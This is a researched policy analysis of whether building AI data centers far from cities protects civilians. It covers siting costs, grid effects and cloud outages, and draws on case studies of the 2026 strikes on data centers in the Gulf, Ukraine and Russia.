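A company that wants power and speed will build in a city if it can get both there. xAI put Colossus 2 in Memphis because it was in a hurry. According to Data Center Map's *xAI Colossus 2*, the company bought an existing warehouse in the Whitehaven area, close to a large gas power plant. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) adds that xAI put its own gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

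Industry figures may not show whether data centers are far from people. Data Center Frontier cites an estimate by the property firm JLL that 64% of North American capacity under construction is in "frontier markets". JLL includes Tennessee in that category, so the figure could include a campus in the middle of Memphis.

Perhaps two-thirds of new American data centers are going roughly where Hendrycks and colleagues would want them, but a much smaller share of the biggest AI campuses appears to be really remote. Companies are also still building in the old hubs. Virginia already has more data centers than any other state, and it also has the most planned, at 287.

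### China's westward programme

China has an official policy of moving data centers inland. Science and Technology Daily (2026), a state newspaper, says the government launched "East Data, West Computing" in 2022 to relocate them from busy eastern cities to rural western provinces with cheap renewable power. The current five-year plan calls for taking the program further, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network* (2026). The government's published reasons are energy and regional development, not protection from attack.

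The results are disputed. In *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Irene and Nick cite 2025 figures from a government research institute showing that the three provinces with the most computing capacity were Hebei, which surrounds Beijing, and Guangdong and Jiangsu on the coast. Only four of the programme's eight hubs are remote. Irene and Nick suggest that it would be more accurate to describe the programme as putting computing 45 minutes outside cities.

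Cheap power hasn't drawn more data centers to western China, partly because electricity is only about 5% of the total three-year cost of a 400-megawatt AI site. Most of the money goes on chips and construction. Chinese planners justified moving data centers west by saying that electricity can make up 70% of operating costs, which don't include those expenses. Skilled staff are also scarce in the west. One western city built a computing center more than 20 kilometers out of town and filled less than half of its racks.

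New construction in China may be shifting to remote regions faster than the 2025 figures suggest. China Daily, a state newspaper with a reason to promote the policy, cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that these regions will account for about 70% of new data center orders. It also quotes an official in Hami who says equipment has arrived before the people to run it.

Building a data center 45 minutes outside a city might be enough to protect civilians. A data center 30 miles from Beijing doesn't help a poor western province, but a missile aimed at it is unlikely to hit Beijing. However, the countryside around China's eastern cities is often crowded too.

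### What does remoteness cost?

Less than the price of the chips might suggest, as long as it causes no delay. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion for its current 946 megawatts. Suppose a company built the same campus 50 miles from the nearest suitable grid connection and pool of workers. The unit costs here are rough assumptions:

| Extra item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
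| Transmission | Two 50-mile lines at $5 million per mile | $500 million |
| Fiber | Two 50-mile routes at $100,000 per mile | $10 million |
| Housing | 6,000 construction workers for two years at $100 a day each | $440 million |
| Higher pay | An extra $20,000 a year for each of those workers | $240 million |
| **Total** | | **$1.19 billion** |

That is about 3% of the cost of the campus. If the company generated its own power instead, it would need about 1,300 megawatts, including cooling. At $2 million per megawatt, gas turbines would cost $2.6 billion, or 7% of the cost of the campus. Companies often buy them anyway. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, at least three of that project's seven American sites will have their own gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

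Delays could cost far more. If $24 billion of the campus is chips and servers that lose their value over five years, every month they sit idle wastes $400 million, so three months of waiting would cost as much as everything in the table. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that large sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, and a long new power line can easily take longer than that to approve and build. Companies will therefore accept a site far from people much more readily if it already has power than if they have to wait for it.

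There may not be many such sites. Janosov (2026), in *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data Centers?*, looked for places that resemble the sites of existing very large data centers, including in their distance from power lines and substations. Janosov's main estimate is that the country could host 24 to 78 gigawatts in total. JLL counts more than 35 gigawatts already under construction across North America. Janosov's estimate depends on companies continuing to choose the same kinds of places, but on-site power plants make that less likely.

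A state that wanted remote data centers could probably cover the extra cost with a sales tax exemption offered only to sites at least a certain distance from a town. At Texas's state rate of 6.25%, exempting $24 billion of equipment is worth $1.5 billion, which is more than the extra cost of the remote campus.

### Local opposition

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to CNBC's count, cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of the votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Mahoney, in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), attributes the results to anger over utility bills and pollution.

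Companies also face local opposition in the countryside. Rural residents were the most worried group in a February survey reported in Investigate Midwest's *Data centers have moved into rural America so have the concerns* (2026). Their main concern was electricity prices, followed by the loss of farmland and the overuse of water. Lordstown, a village near Youngstown, Ohio, has banned future data centers even though it already hosts a Stargate site.

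It's hard to say whether opposition to data centers pushes them toward or away from people overall. A town's ban sends the next project elsewhere, which could be an emptier county or a city's industrial district. Sid Miller, the Texas agriculture commissioner, proposed keeping data centers off the best farmland and steering them toward dry or marginal land, former industrial sites and places with grid access. Some of those places are unpopulated, but others are in the middle of towns.

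State politics could matter more. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that some states are limiting the grounds on which a town can refuse a permit, while New York's governor has imposed a moratorium. Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) reports that Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Texas has a lot of empty land and natural gas, so a long moratorium there would close off some of the best remote sites in the country.

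Opponents of data centers mostly complain about money, land and pollution, not the risk of attack. If officials told a county that it was getting a data center partly because an attack there would kill fewer people, opposition would probably grow.

### Would one state move its data centers alone?

A government has to weigh the lives it would save against the protection it might lose. As before, *p* and *q* are the chances of attack in the city and in the desert, and *L* is the harm to people near the city site. *V* is the value of everything else the government would lose with the data center. If moving costs little, the government gains as long as *q*/*p* is less than 1 + *L*/*V*.

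The rival's choice can change *q*. If only one country moves, its isolated data centers become easier to attack than the rival's, so its risk is higher than if both had moved.

To see how this could play out, set *V* at 100 and *L* at 50, and invent some chances of attack:

| Where the country builds | Where its rival builds | Yearly chance of attack | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | City | 1% | 1.5 |
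| Desert | City | 2% | 2.0 |
| City | Desert | 1% | 1.5 |
| Desert | Desert | 1.2% | 1.2 |

Both countries do best if both move, but neither wants to go first. Once one has moved, the other gains by following, so a reliable promise to move would solve the problem. But this result depends entirely on the invented numbers. If moving alone raised the chance of attack only to 1.3%, the loss would be 1.3, and each country would move without waiting for the other. If staying in the city while the rival moved cut the chance of attack to 0.7%, the loss would be 1.05, and each would want to stay even if the rival promised to move.

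A nearby city may add little protection to a data center in the United States or China, because bombing a nuclear-armed country is already so dangerous. Vogt and Kollars, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, note that a site inside either country already has some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks. An attacker may also be able to avoid the city by hitting a power plant or substation outside it. A small country without nuclear weapons is less able to deter an attack, so it has a stronger reason to keep its chips in populated areas. If it did this to protect military chips, it would violate the ban on human shields.

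*L* barely counts for private companies, because they lose the building but don't pay for most of the harm to the neighbors. A company that thought a city made its chips safer would have a financial reason to build there, and a government that wanted the company to leave would have to pay it or pass a rule.

### Could outsiders check a promise to stay remote?

Governments and companies could have reasons to build large AI data centers far from people. According to *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a large campus is easy to target because it is visible. That visibility would also help a rival check where the campus is.

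Epoch AI already does something like this in China without spy satellites. Its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a campus in Inner Mongolia building by building, using commercial satellite images, company statements and local government notices. From the motion of the cooling fans and the cars parked outside, Epoch AI's analysts judged that one building was running. They saw land clearing in October 2023 and estimate that the first building was operating by June 2025. A government that broke its promise and started a similar campus in a city would therefore give its rival more than a year's notice.

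Satellite images are much less useful for showing what the chips are doing. Epoch AI warns that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find. A government could spread a large project across a dozen of them in ordinary urban business parks. It could also put AI chips into existing urban data centers, which Vogt and Kollars say many owners are doing for commercial reasons. New cooling equipment might reveal some of these conversions. So two governments could use satellite images to check a promise not to build any new campus above 100 megawatts near a city, but they would need inspections to check a promise never to train powerful AI there.

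## How would an attack on an AI data center harm civilians?

An attack on an AI data center could kill or injure people at the site and near it. It could also cut off services and electricity for people hundreds of miles away. Building the data center far from a city greatly reduces the number of people nearby who could be hurt, but does almost nothing to protect the staff or people who rely on its services or share its power supply.

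### Explosions, misses and falling debris

The most obvious danger to neighbors is the weapon itself. A missile that misses a data center is more likely to hit a house if the campus is in a suburb than if it is in a desert. Debris can also kill. On 1 March 2026, debris from a nearby strike damaged an Amazon data center in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI. In a crowded district, similar debris could land on apartments.

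Distance doesn't remove this danger completely, because a drone on its way to a remote campus may fly over several towns, and air defenses may shoot it down above one of them.

### Fire, smoke and fuel

People who live nearby may also breathe in smoke from a burning data center. The Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS) studies the pollution that wars cause. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a conservative count of 27 attacks by 17 October 2026 and warns that data centers are often in populated areas. News coverage has focused on lost services, and the risks from pollution remain poorly understood.

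Accidental fires give some idea of what an attack could do. On 7 May 2026 a fire broke out at a data center in Almere, near Amsterdam, in a utility room that held its backup generators and cooling systems. According to DutchNews' *Almere datacentre fire shuts Utrecht University, hits GPs* (2026), smoke spread so widely that the authorities told residents to close their windows and turn off ventilation. Firefighters took about 12 hours to control the fire. The Next Web, a technology news site, reports that they brought in a fire engine from an airport to cool a diesel tank.

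The Almere site has an 11-megawatt power connection, about 1% of what the largest AI campus draws. A gigawatt campus would have much more to burn, but a fire there wouldn't necessarily make a hundred times as much smoke, because it might stay in one building.

Batteries are a particular worry. Nearly every data center contains a huge quantity of lithium-ion batteries, according to a researcher in the University of Waterloo's *Hidden risks in AI data centres spark new battery safety research*. The Uptime Institute notes that the cells give off hydrogen, carbon monoxide and hydrogen fluoride when they fail. Hydrogen can explode, and the other two gases are poisonous. EPRI's *Failure Event*, an entry in a battery accident database, describes a 2024 explosion and fire in the battery rooms of a Singapore data center that disrupted servers but injured nobody.

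In January 2025, officials told about 1,500 people to leave the area around Moss Landing, California, because of a much bigger battery fire (Fortune, 2025). Moss Landing is one of the world's largest battery storage plants, not a data center, so the fire is probably closer to a worst case.

The number of people at risk depends on where a fire like this happens. Suppose officials had to evacuate everyone within two miles, an area of about 12.6 square miles. They would have to move 126,000 people in a city with 10,000 people per square mile, but only 126 in open country with ten per square mile. Smoke and battery gases also thin out as the wind mixes them with clean air, so they should be much less concentrated a few miles away, although nobody can give a reliable safe distance without measurements from struck sites.

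Diesel can harm people without catching fire if it leaks into the ground or a river. A permit application to England's Environment Agency lists 32 backup generators for one data center, which together could produce about 78 megawatts. Running them all for a day would take about 410 tonnes of fuel. A gigawatt campus that relied entirely on diesel would need about 13 times as much. Many AI campuses will store far less, because some sites generate their own power with gas, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *The AI data center boom will harm the health of communities*.

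The harm from a fuel spill depends on where the water carries the fuel. A spill at a campus 40 miles from a city but upstream of its reservoir could still pollute the city's drinking water.

### The people who work there

An attack would endanger the people working at a data center wherever it is built. A finished campus has few permanent employees, but one under construction may have thousands of workers. Everyone got out of the Almere fire unhurt, but an accidental fire usually gives people some time to leave, and a missile may not.

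A remote site could be slightly worse for the data center's workers. An injured technician may be an hour from a hospital that can treat serious burns, and a rural fire service is less likely to have specialist equipment nearby. If the company houses workers beside the campus, they are also at risk when off duty.

### How cloud customers share machines

An attack can harm people far from the site who use its machines, often without knowing it. A cloud provider rents out computing power and uses software to divide each physical server into several "virtual machines" that work like separate computers, so a bank's payment system and a shop's website can run on the same server. The provider can also move a virtual machine to another server when it needs the space.

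AI services mix their users even more closely. A large model may run on many chips, and the software groups requests from different people, so those chips may process a nurse's question and a student's essay together.

Cloud systems are opaque by design, as ICT4Peace notes, so outsiders can't see which services depend on which data centers. According to RUSI, most states also lack a detailed picture of which large data centers critical services depend on, or where those data centers are.

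### Regions and backups

Providers group their data centers into cloud regions, each covering one area. A region usually has several separate sites, each with its own power and cooling, so that a fire at one leaves the others running. Customers can pay to keep copies of their data and software at two or more of these sites.

Spreading work across several data centers in the same region protects well against accidents but less well in a war, because an enemy can hit more than one of them. Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on the same morning. Amazon advised its customers to move their work to regions outside the conflict, and Just Security found that Amazon's Emirati data centers were still disrupted eleven days later.

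Work can move to another region only if several things are already in place:

- The other region has a recent copy of the data.
- The customer's software is ready to run there.
- The provider has enough spare machines, even if thousands of customers arrive at once.
- The law lets the customer keep its data in that country.

Engineers measure a backup plan by how much recent data a failure would destroy and how long the service would take to return. Suppose a hospital copies its records to another region every midnight, and an attack destroys its main data center at 6 p.m. The hospital loses 18 hours of records and then needs time to start its systems from the copy.

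Continuously copying data to a second site nearly eliminates data loss. But to keep the two copies identical, a system must wait for both sites to record each change before it confirms a payment, which is quick within a region but much slower across a continent. Customers who want speed may therefore keep an identical copy nearby and a slightly older one far away, but they may lose the nearby copy in the same attack.

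### When services stop and when data disappears

A service can stop even if the servers survive. In the fire at NorthC's data center in Almere, no servers burned, but the company cut power to the data halls on the fire brigade's instructions. The halls did not get temporary power until six days after the fire, and customers then restarted in phases, according to NL Times' *NorthC data center in Almere back online after fire* (2026).

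A fire at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon in September 2025 took 647 government systems offline, including the 119 emergency call system, according to Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*. The fire destroyed only 96 of them. Operators shut down the other 551 to protect them from the heat.

South Korea had two other government data centers, in Gwangju and Daegu, but they could not take over most of the work. Only 28 of the 647 systems had a backup arrangement for their servers, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. Officials also judged that an internal file store used across the government could not be recovered because nobody had backed it up. Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* reports a loss of 858 terabytes.

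Commercial customers have made the same mistake. A 2021 fire at a data center in Strasbourg took down more than 3.6 million webpages, according to Moffett and Travers. Several companies lost all their data, as the firefighters' union IAFF reports in *Data centers are booming*.

These buildings were all much smaller than a large AI campus. How many people lose services depends mainly on what runs in a building and whether a working copy exists elsewhere, and much less on how much power the building uses.

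### Hospitals, banks and emergency services

The Almere outage affected many kinds of organizations. A doctor's practice in Amsterdam lost access to patient records, appointments and phone numbers, and had to set up an emergency line. Pharmacies also had problems, and Utrecht University closed because its entry passes stopped working. w.media's *Fire at NorthC data center disrupts universities, healthcare, and public transport* (2026) reports that public transport in Utrecht province lost its emergency communications. According to the technology news site The Stack, a Dutch water board had outages, and a ferry company operating between Britain and France blamed the same fire.

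Banks are vulnerable because a payment fails if any system it depends on is down. The strikes in the Gulf disrupted banking, payments, transport and deliveries. A family with cash can manage for a few days, but a shop that can't pay its suppliers may soon run out of food.

Most people in outages like these probably lose time and money rather than their health. Deaths are possible, for example if a doctor can't look up a patient's allergies or an emergency call doesn't get through. Such deaths are hard to count because many of the patients were already seriously ill.

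A good fallback can greatly reduce the harm from an outage. Flevo Hospital in Almere ran some of its systems through the site that burned, but it was able to limit the effects. South Korea's disease control agency lost its reporting system for a month and tracked outbreaks by telephone, spreadsheets and online forms.

Relying on AI could make outages harder to work around. A clinic can print its appointment list every evening, but it usually can't keep a spare copy of a commercial AI model, because only the provider has the weights. The clinic could switch to another company's model to draft letters, but it would want to test a replacement before trusting it to decide which patients to see first. It could go back to doing the work by hand only if it still had enough trained staff.

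### Three types of AI data center

The harm to distant civilians depends on what the data center does.

An attack on a site used only for training would not interrupt any service to customers. If the developer had saved copies of the model's weights elsewhere, it could resume training from the latest one. People outside the company might not notice any effect for months.

If a site also runs models for users, the company's other sites can take over after an attack if they have the same weights and enough free chips. If the company has *n* equal sites, each using a share *u* of its capacity, the remaining sites can absorb the loss of one as long as *u* is no more than (*n* − 1)/*n*. With four sites, the limit is 75%. If all four are 85% busy and one is lost, the other three will have to drop about 12% of requests.

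A general cloud site with AI chips is likely to do the most harm to distant civilians if it fails. An attacker may want to stop the AI, but the same building could hold medical records, payroll systems and tax files. Two of the Yandex sites hit in October are of this type.

These differences affect how much remote siting achieves. As before, the benefit of moving is gone once the chance of attack rises by a factor of 1 + *L*/*R*, with *L* for the harm to neighbors and *R* for the harm that remains. Staff belong in *R*, since moving the site doesn't protect them. Set *L* at 50 in every case, and invent some values for *R*:

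| Type of data center | Harm that remains after moving (*R*) | Rise in the chance of attack that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 5 | 11 times as likely |
| Also runs AI for users | 50 | Twice as likely |
| General cloud with AI chips | 500 | 1.1 times as likely |

If moving a data center doesn't change the chance of an attack, it prevents the same amount of harm in all three cases. But a small increase in that chance would cancel the benefit for the general cloud site, while it would take a much larger increase to cancel it for the training site.

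It is hard to say how much AI capacity falls into each of the three types. The IEA found that AI's energy use has shifted from training to inference, but this doesn't show what else is in the buildings that house the chips. Planned American grid rules would not separate the three types either. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes a draft category from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for power grids. The category groups AI training, AI services, ordinary software and cryptocurrency mining together, and owners would have to register sites of 50 megawatts or more with high-voltage connections.

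A company that finishes training a model may use the same chips to run it, so a data center whose loss would not have disrupted civilian services could be supporting hospitals a few months later.

### Sharing a power grid

Most large data centers take electricity from high-voltage lines that also supply homes and businesses. If the supply falters, batteries immediately power the machines until backup generators start. The data center may then stop drawing power from the grid.

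That protects the computers but can disturb everyone else's supply. Power stations have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use. If a very large customer suddenly disconnects, the power stations keep producing the same amount for a moment. The grid's frequency then rises above its normal 60 hertz (cycles per second), and voltage rises too. If either rises too high, it can damage equipment or cause more customers and power stations to disconnect.

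On 22 July 2026, a connection on a power line in Virginia failed. Nearby data centers switched to their own power supplies, which removed almost 3,000 megawatts of demand from the grid. The resulting rise in voltage caused more data centers to disconnect, bringing the total to about 3,800 megawatts. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, called it the largest event of its kind in PJM's history. Demand across its network fell by 3.8% in about a minute.

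Grid frequency reached 60.092 hertz. Operators reduced generation and corrected the imbalance within nine minutes, and the data centers were back on the grid within half an hour. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

An earlier incident, in July 2024, removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. NERC's *Incident Review* found that frequency returned to normal in about four minutes, but most of the lost demand stayed off the grid for hours. NERC (2026) says it has analyzed many such losses since 2022 that planning studies did not predict.

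Nobody attacked a data center in these incidents, and the computers mostly had backup power. But a campus that switches to its own generators has the same immediate effect on the grid as one destroyed by a missile, because both stop drawing power. The eastern grid has already coped with drops in demand larger than any single campus now running could cause, so an attack on one campus there would probably not black out a city.

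A sudden loss of demand disrupts a small grid more than a large one. Losing 1,000 megawatts is 1% of demand on a grid that supplies 100,000 megawatts, but 20% on one that supplies 5,000. The Texas grid, which is largely separate from the rest of the country's, is between these sizes. Its operator, ERCOT, has found that the grid can suddenly lose at most 3,200 megawatts of demand and keep its frequency stable. Four groups of large customers could exceed that limit at their full approved capacity, although all four were below it when ERCOT assessed them. Some planned data centers could use more than 4,000 megawatts each, according to E&E News' *Texas takes aim at threat of ‘cascading’ outages*, so one campus might eventually exceed the limit by itself.

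Moving data centers away from a city doesn't reduce any of these harms, but spacing them farther from each other might. The data centers clustered in Loudoun County, Virginia, can draw about 4,250 megawatts and are close enough together to react to the same disturbance. Remote campuses built in a similar cluster around one cheap source of power would have the same problem.

New rules could help prevent the loss of one campus from causing others to disconnect from the grid. Federal regulators ordered NERC to submit its first mandatory standards for these sites by the end of 2026. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM filed separate proposals in November. But according to PJM, NERC's first standards won't include a requirement for how large a disturbance a data center must tolerate without disconnecting. NERC expects to add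 that in 2027.

Civilians would face a more direct danger if an attack damaged a power station or power line that they shared with the data center. They could lose power for heating, water pumps and home medical equipment, even if they lived far from the data center.

A campus with its own power plant and no grid connection avoids most of these effects. If a campus keeps a grid connection as a backup, losing its own plant could suddenly add 1,000 megawatts of demand to the grid. The grid would then have too little power instead of too much, and operators might have to cut off other customers to keep it stable.

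### Which harms does distance reduce?

| Harm | Does distance from people reduce it? | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbors killed or injured by the explosion or a miss | Yes, greatly | The weapon's accuracy and size |
| People hurt by drones or missiles shot down on the way | Partly | The route and where air defenses fire |
| Smoke and battery gases | Yes, greatly | The wind, and how much burns |
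| Fuel in drinking water | Partly | Where the water flows |
| Staff killed or injured | No, and help may be further away | Warning time and the number of people on site |
| Loss of cloud services | No | Working copies and spare machines elsewhere |
| Permanent loss of data | No | The age and location of the latest copy |
| Loss of AI services | No | Free chips elsewhere, and whether users have a fallback |
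| Grid disturbance when the campus stops drawing power | No | The size of the grid and whether other data centers disconnect |
| Power cuts from damage to shared plants or lines | No | Whether homes have another source of supply |

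## What did the attacks on data centers in 2026 do to civilians?

The attacks cut off payments, transport, internet access and other services for a great many people, some of them in other countries. News reports describe no deaths at the data centers and few injuries nearby. But nobody seems to have published a separate casualty count for the data centers struck in the Gulf, Tehran or Kyiv. The best evidence on casualties therefore comes from three Russian sites that Ukraine hit in October.

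### The Gulf and Tehran

Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March. Besides the direct damage, the strikes disrupted the power supply and set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was also damaged. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the damage as moderate but the disruption as extensive.

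Six months later, Amazon gave up on recovering some of its customers' data, though accounts of how much differ. *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*, an article by the independent Russian news site Meduza, covers Amazon's statement of 15 September and reports that data was permanently lost in one of the three Emirati zones (the separately powered parts of a cloud region) and in every zone in Bahrain. Amazon was still trying to recover data in the other two Emirati zones. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a smaller loss, limited to data held only at two of the damaged sites. If Meduza is right, there may have been more damage after 1 March, because one damaged site doesn't easily explain the loss of data in every zone in Bahrain. Amazon said most customers could resume work in other regions using backups or data they could still reach.

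Neither CSIS nor the Council on Foreign Relations mentions deaths or injuries at the Amazon sites, but neither was trying to count them. Building far from where people live would have been difficult in Bahrain, where about 1.6 million people live on roughly 300 square miles.

On 11 March a strike hit a data center in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, a state bank. According to CSIS, the site held salary data for the Iranian army and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and the strike disrupted their pay. It also knocked out the bank's online services, at least temporarily, which would have affected civilian customers.

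The same day, an outlet affiliated with the Guard Corps listed 29 technology sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE that Iran planned to strike. In October, Iran's security chief again warned that data centers, along with the undersea cables connected to them, would be targets if fighting resumed. By then, the UAE was reportedly reviewing its plans for Stargate UAE, an AI campus that Iran had threatened by name and that developers first imagined covering ten square miles.

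### Ukrainian data centers

Russia began striking Ukrainian data centers in September. An attack on 23 September cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, according to Ukrainian officials cited in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026). At two or three people per household, that is 200,000 to 300,000 people. Some of the damaged facilities had to shut down completely.

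By 8 October, Russian forces had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies and had attacked some of them more than once, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (2026) reports that at least eight major data centers were hit across Kyiv and that there were widespread internet blackouts.

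Russia's defense ministry said the sites processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. But Russia also called the attacks a "mandatory digital detox", in the words of a Meduza headline. That phrase sounds more like a joke about cutting off civilians than a description of a military aim.

The number of people hurt in these strikes is unclear. Russia was bombing Kyiv almost around the clock at the time, so casualties at data centers would be hard to separate from the rest. Ukrainian officials responded by moving equipment underground and some infrastructure abroad.

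### The drone strikes on Yandex

Yandex runs Russia's best-known search engine, along with taxis, food delivery, maps, email, payments and a large cloud business. Ukrainian drones hit three of its six major data centers in four days. All three were well outside Moscow, but none was really remote.

On 8 October, drones started a fire in Sasovo, a small town about 200 miles southeast of Moscow, on the grounds of Sasta, a machine-tool plant under Western sanctions. Yandex had to shut down a data center that occupied former Sasta premises. Meduza reported that nobody was hurt and that it was unclear whether the attackers were aiming at the plant or the data center. The strikes on Kaluga and Vladimir over the next three days suggest that the data center was at least one of the targets.

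On the night of 9 October, air defenses shot down 26 drones over the Kaluga region, some of them above the city of Kaluga, about 100 miles southwest of Moscow, where the data center stands in an industrial park. The regional governor reported nine people injured, five of them in hospital in stable condition, and damage to houses in two districts (Proskura, 2026, *«Яндекс» снова под ударом*). Yandex said there were no casualties at the data center, though several of its modules were completely out of action. The injuries therefore came from the wider attack on the region, and it isn't clear whether any were connected with the drones aimed at the data center.

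**Vladimir, 11 October.** Drones hit a suburb of Vladimir, about 110 miles east of Moscow, and started a fire. The data center stopped completely, and officials evacuated the nearest homes. Two substations went offline, cutting power to 5,000 residents, and the attack also interrupted heating and water. Petrova (2026), in *Электроснабжение, прерванное из-за атаки БПЛА во Владимире, восстановлено на 80%*, reports that workers fully restored heating and water, and 80% of the power, later that day. The governor had no information about injuries and said the attack had destroyed no homes.

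These early reports come from officials and the company, who had reasons to play down the harm, though the governor of Kaluga did report nine injuries.

### What people in Russia and abroad lost

After the Sasovo strike, the monitoring group NetBlocks found that connectivity on Yandex's network had fallen to about 70% of normal. Users had trouble reaching news sites, Russian Railways and the classified advertising site Avito, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026). But Yandex's search and taxi services stayed online that day.

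The strikes on Kaluga and Vladimir disrupted many more everyday services. People couldn't call a taxi, pay, order food or check their email. The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) also lists maps, car-sharing, banking and streaming. Government agencies and private firms that relied on Yandex's machines had problems too.

Most of the disruption was inconvenient, but some of it could have been dangerous. The attacks disrupted services that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Some Yandex Pay customers couldn't access their money, and one wrote that they had none left for food. Yandex said the funds were safe but couldn't say when everything would work again.

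The outages also affected other countries. People in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food through Yandex, and users in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia reported similar problems.

### Why so much failed at once

Yandex had prepared for the loss of one data center with regular drills in which it shut down one of its six and moved the work to the others, according to BBC News Russian findings reported by Meduza. But the drones hit three sites before Yandex could repair the first.

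The earlier limit on how much of its capacity a company can use, (*n* − 1)/*n* for the loss of one of *n* equal sites, becomes (*n* − *k*)/*n* for the loss of *k*. With six sites, the limits are:

| Sites lost | Highest share of capacity the company can be using |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 50% |

Yandex's sites were not all the same size, and Kaluga lost only some of its modules. But Kaluga was the company's most powerful data center, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts. To prepare for the loss of three sites, Yandex would have had to leave roughly half of its machines idle in normal times, which few companies would pay for.

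After the Vladimir strike, Yandex called its remaining capacity unstable and put the cloud platform in emergency mode. It told customers to rent backup capacity from competitors, including VK. But LB.ua's *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026) lists outages at VK among the causes of disruption that month, so moving to a competitor in the same country did not guarantee reliable service.

On the day of the Vladimir strike, Yandex also changed its user agreement to classify drone and missile attacks as events beyond its control and to disclaim liability for the consequences. This probably left many customers to bear their own losses.

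Yandex's attempt to hide the sites hadn't protected them either. Verstka, an independent Russian outlet, found that the company had blurred its four cloud data centers, including those in Sasovo and Kaluga, on its own maps.

### How long recovery took

Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services by 29 October, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). That was three weeks after the Sasovo strike, though many services came back sooner. Other functions may still have been missing on that date.

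Some customers permanently lost data. On 10 November, Yandex said its engineers had restored access to 97.16% of customer data in its cloud. They couldn't recover the other 2.84% because equipment was severely damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data.

Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) uses an earlier company report to estimate that the lost data could come to about 100,000 terabytes. That would be more than 100 times what the South Korean government lost in the Daejeon fire. The estimate treats the 2.84% as a share of everything in Yandex's cloud, but The Moscow Times describes it as a share of the data the strikes affected, which would make the loss smaller.

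Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reports that by 2 December Yandex had restored access to 99.99% of the files on Yandex Disk, its file storage service. If the service holds billions of files, at least hundreds of thousands were still inaccessible.

The buildings will take longer to repair. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) cites an industry source who said new equipment for the three sites could take up to six months to arrive. ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026) reports that Yandex has turned on backups by default and is spreading its cloud over new, separate sites in Russia's regions.

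### The AI computers in the same buildings

Yandex trained AI models on three supercomputers, two in Sasovo and one in Vladimir. It was unclear at first what had happened to them, but Yandex later moved all three to a new location. They run on Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia will struggle to replace because of export controls. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) notes that the country's AI industry was already short of chips and electricity.

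People lost taxi and payment services because Yandex's cloud and consumer services depended on the same sites as the supercomputers. If the supercomputers had been in separate buildings a few miles away, an attacker who wanted only to slow Russian AI could have left the cloud alone. Ukraine may have wanted more than that, since it described the strikes as retaliation for attacks on its own data centers.

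On 14 October, Ukrainian drones targeted a major data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building in the Saratov region, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Sberbank Data Center After Yandex Attacks* (2026). CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) treats the strike as a blow to Russia's AI plans. An unfinished data center, unlike a working one, has few or no users to cut off, so the main danger was to construction workers and neighbors.

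People living near the Sberbank data center could have been at serious risk. NV's *Ukrainian drones strike Sberbank mega data center in Saratov Oblast* (2026) reports that the site is in Balakovo, a city of roughly 180,000 people, and that the drones also targeted energy infrastructure next to the data center. One of Russia's largest nuclear power plants is just outside the city.

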